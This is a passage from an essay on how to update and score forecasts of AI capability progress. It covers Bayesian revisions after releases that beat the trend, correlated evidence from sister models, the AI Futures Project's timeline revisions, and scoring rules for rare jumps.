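|---|---|---|
| Old pace, no jump, and a lucky score | 74% | 20% |
| Old pace and a jump | 6% | 41% |
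| Doubled pace | 20% | 39% |

Overall, the 7-point record favours the doubled pace by about 2.5 to 1. The expected drift rises to 18.6 points a year. This revision is three times as large as the one caused by the on-trend release, and in the opposite direction. The estimated jump rate should rise too, but by less than if a jump had definitely happened, because the chance that one did is only about 45%.

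The expected size of a jump also changes. A third jump of 7 points would leave the average size near 6.6. A third jump of 12 points would raise it to 8.2 and nearly double the average squared size, from 40 to 75. The safety team's forecast would therefore change more than the bettor's.

Several surprises in a row should change a forecast much more than one. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example from software engineering (SWE). Its author found Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 well above expectations but updated only modestly, because some models are bound to be large jumps. The author updated more when Opus 4.6 also beat expectations soon afterwards.

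In the simplest method of the AI Futures Project's August forecast, correcting for one unusual model, Mythos Preview, delays the arrival of an Automated Coder by about half a year. The method takes the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the result doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo started from a speed-up of 2 and assumed that an Automated Coder would need 20, which is 4.2 doublings away. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling about every two months, or about every 3.5 months after correcting for Mythos Preview being above Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. Counting from mid-August 2026, these three doubling times give an Automated Coder in about May 2027, November 2027 and May 2028, respectively.

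### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, which Epoch AI scores separately. If a company released three sister models like these, each as far above trend as the 7-point record, a forecaster might treat the scores as independent, multiply three likelihood ratios of 2.5 to get about 16 to 1, and raise the chance of a doubled pace from 20% to 80%.

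But sister models probably share data, methods and much of their training. When n scores have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With a correlation of 0.8, three models are worth 1.15. The combined ratio is about 2.9 to 1, and the chance of a doubled pace rises to 42%. That is hardly more than the 39% from one model. Two models from rival companies would usually be better evidence than three from the same one, although rivals also copy one another and take many of the same tests.

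Reliance on shared tests is a serious problem in this field. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined a selected public record of AI progress up to August 2026, in which 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. A flaw in METR's tasks could therefore affect most of this evidence at once. Costa measured the concentration by adding up the squares of each source's share of the results. The total was 0.542, equivalent to only 1.85 equally represented sources (1/0.542). Costa selected the systems rather than attempting a census, so METR's exact share would differ in another sample.

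### How often and how far to revise

*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020), the best-known study of updating style, used data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. It found that the most accurate forecasters revised their probabilities often and by small amounts, while less accurate ones tended to stick with their first judgment or make rare, large revisions. This is a correlation, and people who revise often may also read more or care more about the question, but it is still a good reason to make only small updates after most AI releases.

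Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, provide a test of whether someone's beliefs move too much. If p is the probability of an event, the forecaster's uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions. For someone who uses evidence correctly,

expected movement = starting uncertainty − expected final uncertainty.

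A forecaster who updates correctly expects their next revision to average zero. Their revisions are therefore uncorrelated, and the expected squares add up to the total reduction in uncertainty. For a question that starts at 44% and resolves either way, the expected sum of squared revisions is 0.44 × 0.56 ≈ 0.25. A forecaster who swings by 20 percentage points at each of seven records in a year reaches 7 × 0.2² = 0.28 before the question resolves.

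One such year could be bad luck, so the test needs many questions. Even a good forecaster can end a year less certain than before. When a reader asked whether data from 2026 would reduce uncertainty about the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average but could easily increase the uncertainty. Evidence for later arrival would spread the probability over more years.

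Frequent small revisions and rare large ones can both be correct in the same forecast. Suppose the question is whether a jump will happen by a fixed date twelve months away, and jumps occur at a constant rate of 0.58 a year. The correct probability starts at 44% and falls by three to five points each month without a jump. If a jump comes halfway through the year, the probability goes from 25% to 100% in a day. A forecaster should therefore expect to make many small reductions and, in some years, one very large increase. A forecaster who has learned never to move more than a few points at a time would raise the probability too little after a jump.

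A large revision is also correct when new evidence is far more likely under one explanation than another, or when forecasters find a mistake in their own reasoning. It is harder to justify when the news was mostly predictable. Suppose a forecaster thinks an upcoming report has an even chance of finding that the pace has doubled, and would move their forecast to 70% if it did and 20% if it did not. Their forecast before publication should already be 45%, the average of the two.

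In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend deciding in advance what should trigger a reassessment. One of their examples is AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Writing the triggers down makes it harder to explain away a surprise, and keeps forecasters from rethinking everything after each impressive release.

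### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project regularly publishes its revisions, so its record illustrates these problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The scenario kept 2027 partly because he still considered it the most likely single year. Many readers probably mistook the most likely year for the median.

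| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median: 2028, up from 2027 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028, down from late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All six authors: likely in 2027 |

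The April 2026 figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestones differ, so the rows do not form a single series. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other.

The last revision was the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) name METR's assessment of Anthropic as its biggest single cause. They translate METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress from AI alone, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

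A surprise of that size can justify a large revision. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10% chance to a different model that made the same speed-up 40% likely. The evidence favours that model by 10 to 1, so its probability rises to 53%. But the forecaster has seen only METR's estimate, not the speed-up itself. If METR had a 10% chance of reporting such a speed-up when it was not real, the ratio falls to about 3.4 to 1 and the probability to 27%. A very large revision therefore depends as much on the reliability of METR's estimate as on the size of the estimated speed-up.

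The way Lifland and colleagues updated their model adds to the uncertainty. They kept only the simulated runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, three months later. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median moved later because the speed-up was then growing less abruptly. Filtering runs this way is legitimate, but when few runs match, the answer depends on extreme combinations of assumptions that the modellers had little reason to get exactly right.

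Lifland and colleagues' simpler methods are therefore important support. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent pace gave July or September 2027, and the other simple models gave dates up to mid-2028. The forecast assumes that the recent pace is real and that nobody slows down deliberately, but it does not depend on further acceleration. They describe their analysis of what the old model got wrong as highly preliminary.

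Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, based on evidence the companies had already published. He also worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility, and he puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%. His complaint fits the rule about predictable news, because a forecaster who expected METR to find roughly what it found had no reason to wait for the report before revising.

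The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens after the speed-up. According to Globaia, 2027 would bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate if the current pace holds. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model predicts four to five years' worth. A forecaster who gives this feedback loop a 30% chance would have a median of about two years' progress and a mean of about 2.75.

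### Panels and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter than the usual ones at 50%. The median forecasts were 3 to 3.5 hours. METR's chart had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will be near 12 hours at the end of the year, three or four times the panel's forecast. The panel therefore probably underestimated progress, but we can't tell from one question whether it missed a jump or expected too little steady progress.

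Forecasters have also disagreed about how much future evidence should change their estimates. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. It then asked how likely this would be if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The surveyed experts thought such agreement would make a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Conditional questions like this are useful because they record in advance how much each person expects to change their forecast if the evidence arrives. METR's 2026 estimate of a doubling at Anthropic falls short of the threefold threshold, so it does not settle who was right.

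Longer-range forecasts have mostly moved earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates on the forecasting platform Metaculus for human-level AI, as judged by specific tests, have gone from 50 years away to about five. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047. Forecasters whose estimates keep moving in one direction have probably been updating too slowly. But these forecasters were all watching the same few years of progress, so their errors are closer to one repeated mistake than to many independent ones.

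None of these records is enough to rank the forecasters reliably, because most of the questions are still open. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Scoring forecasts of rare jumps

The Brier score, the squared error of a probability, works well when many questions resolve. A yearly question about a jump resolves too rarely. Suppose the true chance is 44%, and one forecaster always says 44% while another says 20%. After each quiet year, the second forecaster gets the better score. The first does better on average by 0.24² ≈ 0.058 a year, but the difference varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.24. At the usual 95% level, it would take about

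(1.645 × 0.24 / 0.058)² ≈ 46 years

for the average advantage to stand out from luck.

Scoring the whole distribution of gains gives more information each year. The logarithmic score rewards a forecaster according to the probability density they gave to the gain that actually occurred. Compare the drift-only forecast with the one that includes jumps at a known rate:

| Gain in the year | Better forecast | Advantage |
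|---|---|---|
| 13.4 points, typical without a jump | Drift only | 1.7 to 1 |
| 19.7 points, typical with one jump | With jumps | 3.6 to 1 |
| 26.0 points, typical with two jumps | With jumps | About 900 to 1 |

A forecaster who ignores jumps scores slightly better in most years than one who allows for them, but much worse in years with a jump. Ranking the two by the number of years won would wrongly favor the one who ignores jumps. On the logarithmic score, the forecaster who allows for jumps gains about as much in a typical jump year as they lose in two and a half quiet years.

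Forecasters can also test their predictions on more events by using several thresholds at once or by predicting jumps in each company's own best score. There were nine company jumps while the frontier had two. These events are correlated, so the nine jumps provide less evidence than nine independent tests would, but more than two.

Intermediate predictions also resolve sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but says that more precise definitions and predictions for the period before the deadline would have been better. If the deadline passes without powerful AI, that will barely distinguish a forecaster who said 6% from one who said 1%. Their forecasts for the preceding year could show much more clearly whose picture of progress was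 right.

Every question also needs to name the version of the index and the date when the scores will be read. Costa compared seven models on the old and new versions of METR's suite and found that each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (interval 1.02 to 1.39). A question that didn't specify the version could resolve either way for the same models.
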